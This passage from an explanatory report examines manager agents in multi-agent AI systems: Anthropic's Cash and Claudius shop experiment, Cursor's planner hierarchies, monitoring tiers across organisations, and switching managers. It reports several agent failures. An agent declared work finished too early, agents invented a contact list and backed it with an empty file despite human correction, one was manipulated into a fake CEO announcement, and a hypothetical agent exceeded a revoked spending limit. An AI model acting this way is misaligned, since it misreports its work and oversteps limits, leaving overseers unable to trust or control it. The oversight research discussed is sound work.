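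The approval record is better evidence because it shows directly what the manager did. Cash, the manager, was supposed to stop Claudius, the shopkeeper, from being too generous, but it approved nearly nine out of ten requests. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, neither agent noticed that US law forbids such contracts. A third agent, which designed and sold merchandise, was more successful, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

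Cash's authority was also insecure. While staff were voting on a name for the new chief executive, someone persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", and then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in. An agent that can't verify who its manager is may be persuaded to take orders from the wrong person.

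Andon Labs has since put lead agents in charge of larger businesses. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the lead agent at Andon Labs' café had advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers, while sub-agents handled purchasing, customers and logistics. At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so the company is responsible if the agent treats them badly.

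### Cursor's move from equals to planners

Cursor began with agents of equal status. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how they shared a file in which each agent claimed a task and reported progress. Only one agent could edit the file at a time, so that two agents would not claim the same task. But agents kept this access too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three.

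A new method that let agents read the file freely fixed some of this, but not the deeper problem that agents chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts of the project. Srinivasan and colleagues saw similar behavior in the teams they used to study diffusion of responsibility.

Cursor then went through several kinds of hierarchy:

- A planner wrote the plan, a lead agent carried it out with the help of workers, and a judge decided whether to continue. This solved many of the problems, but everyone had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt.
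- A single lead agent did both the planning and the supervising. It had about ten different duties, and it began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too early.
- Planners, subplanners and workers each had a narrow role. This is the version that ran for a week and built most of the browser, an experiment that Fortune (2026) covered in January.

Cursor also tried using one agent to check and merge all the workers' output. Hundreds of workers had to wait for this agent, which slowed the whole system, so Cursor removed it. Requiring every change to be free of errors caused similar delays, because many agents would try to fix the same small mistake at once. Lin concluded that it was better to accept a low, steady error rate and fix the remaining errors before release.

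The account shows that equal agents can fail in these ways, and that a hierarchy can also fail if one agent has too much to do. It can't show that equal agents need a manager, because Cursor's had to coordinate through one awkward file and nobody tested a team of equals with better tools. Cursor was also revising its instructions throughout, and Lin thinks the instructions mattered more than the models or the software around them.

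A later Cursor test was better controlled, but it compared two hierarchical systems with each other. According to The Decoder, an old and a new version of the swarm each tried to rebuild SQLite, a well-known database program, from its manual. After four hours, the new version passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models used, while the old one passed 11% to 77%. With one of the models, the old version produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits in two hours and the new version fewer than 1,000.

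Much of the trouble had moved from the workers to the planners. Two planners would build the same feature in different places, or keep undoing each other's changes. Even with a clear hierarchy, the planners needed a way to agree, so Cursor had them record their decisions in shared documents. When two agents' edits conflicted, a neutral third agent resolved the conflict, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

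### Who can monitor a manager across organisations

Anthropic could read every message between Cash and Claudius, and Cursor logged everything its agents did. This is possible because a single company ran all the agents. Reid and colleagues base their three tiers of governance on whether that is the case:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example | What monitoring is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | A company's own coding agents | The organisation can log and test the whole system |
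| Federated | Several organisations under a shared agreement or a platform's terms | A buyer's agent dealing with suppliers' agents in a marketplace | Each can inspect its own agents; shared systems must link the records |
| Open | No common authority | A personal agent dealing with unknown agents online | Each can monitor its own agents and what they exchange with others |

Reid and colleagues count a department or even a team as an organisation if it governs its own agents, so the boundary between organisations can lie within a company. The compute night would be federated if Nadia's, Viktor's, Omar's and Rosa's teams each controlled their own agent, even though they all work for the same employer.

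Full access to the record doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand what happened. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which one of four agents organising an event invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. The complete record was available, but nothing in it marked the file as having no source.

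In the federated tier, no organisation has the complete record, so each client of a shared manager may see only its own treatment. Reid and colleagues propose three things that would let investigators connect the records:

- an identity for each agent that links it to a responsible organisation and that others can check;
- a shared log that reveals any later tampering;
- a digital signature from each organisation on its own agents' records.

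A signature stops the organisation from presenting a different version of a record later, though it doesn't prove that the record is true. The agreement can also require members to report incidents and test their agents together. Some patterns are visible only when a platform combines everyone's data. Reid and colleagues suggest combining data mainly to detect price-fixing, but it could also reveal a manager that regularly puts one client first. The organisations may not have to reveal everything. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

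In the open tier, nobody can require agents to identify themselves, so an agent that cheats can return under another name, and one operator can pose as many independent ones. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. An organisation can limit what its own agent may spend or reveal and can break off contact, but it can't inspect a manager that belongs to someone else.

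### Whether anyone can switch

A user of a coding product can sometimes change the manager just by choosing another model. Cursor moved from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's during its project, and Ding and colleagues ran eight models as main agents in the same program. But every run in those tests started from scratch. A user who switches halfway through a project also needs the new manager to have the old one's history, permissions and perhaps reputation.

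**History** is easiest to transfer to a new manager when it is recorded in the work itself. Cursor's agents keep design decisions in shared documents and practical lessons in a folder that every new agent receives, and the code shows what they have finished. In an early version, each cycle began with a fresh start to stop agents from drifting off course. A replacement planner could therefore learn a lot from these files. A manager that has learned its clients' preferences over months of private conversation would be harder to replace, unless the clients can take a usable copy of what it learned.

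Common protocols help with part of the handover from one manager to another. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, which standardises how agents connect to tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which standardises how they send each other messages and tasks. If both managers support these protocols, the new one can use the same tools and contact the same agents without custom connections. It still has to find out what the old manager had promised and why.

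**Permissions** are easier to move if the user's organisation controls them. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity in the organisation's access system instead of an employee's login. The organisation can then withdraw the old manager's access and give it to the new one. But suppliers' identity systems can make it hard for customers to change supplier, and no institution has taken responsibility for connecting those systems. An organisation that uses one supplier's identities throughout may have to set up every permission again to move to another.

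Withdrawing permission also has to take effect in time. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer cuts its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price that the buyer no longer allows. If an organisation shuts down a manager but not the sub-agents it created, the sub-agents may also carry on working. A complete exit means stopping them too, and having the system check authority before each important action.

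**Reputation** is the hardest to move. A good record is useful elsewhere only if others believe it, and an agent can invent satisfied clients by registering under many names. Reid and colleagues also cite evidence that language models give too much weight to praise when summarising opinions of an agent. As of August 2026, they knew of no reputation system in use that dealt with both problems. Project NANDA at MIT is building a registry that would collect ratings from many operators. Records that follow an agent everywhere would help honest agents switch.

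Agents are less free to change managers than users are to change products. Sub-agents exist only until their task ends, and Claudius couldn't dismiss Cash. In a federated system, an agent could change managers if its owner and the shared rules allowed it, but Reid and colleagues found few companies that deliberately connect agents, even internally. The pressure on most managers in use today therefore comes from customers who might change products, not from the agents they manage.

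MA-Gym and MS-Eval didn't measure how much work a team loses when it changes managers, and neither Anthropic nor Cursor reports a figure. Reid and colleagues describe lock-in as a risk without estimating its size. The size matters because the more work a team would lose by leaving, the more a manager can take from it before anyone leaves.

Researchers could use MA-Gym for a first estimate of how much replacing the manager hurts a team's results. It already lets workers join and leave during a project. Researchers could also replace the manager halfway through, give the new one either the full history, a summary or nothing, and compare the results with those of a team that kept its manager. The difference between the results with the full history and with nothing would show how much portable records help. If the team did much worse than the one that kept its manager even with the full history,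 better export tools wouldn't be enough to make switching easy.
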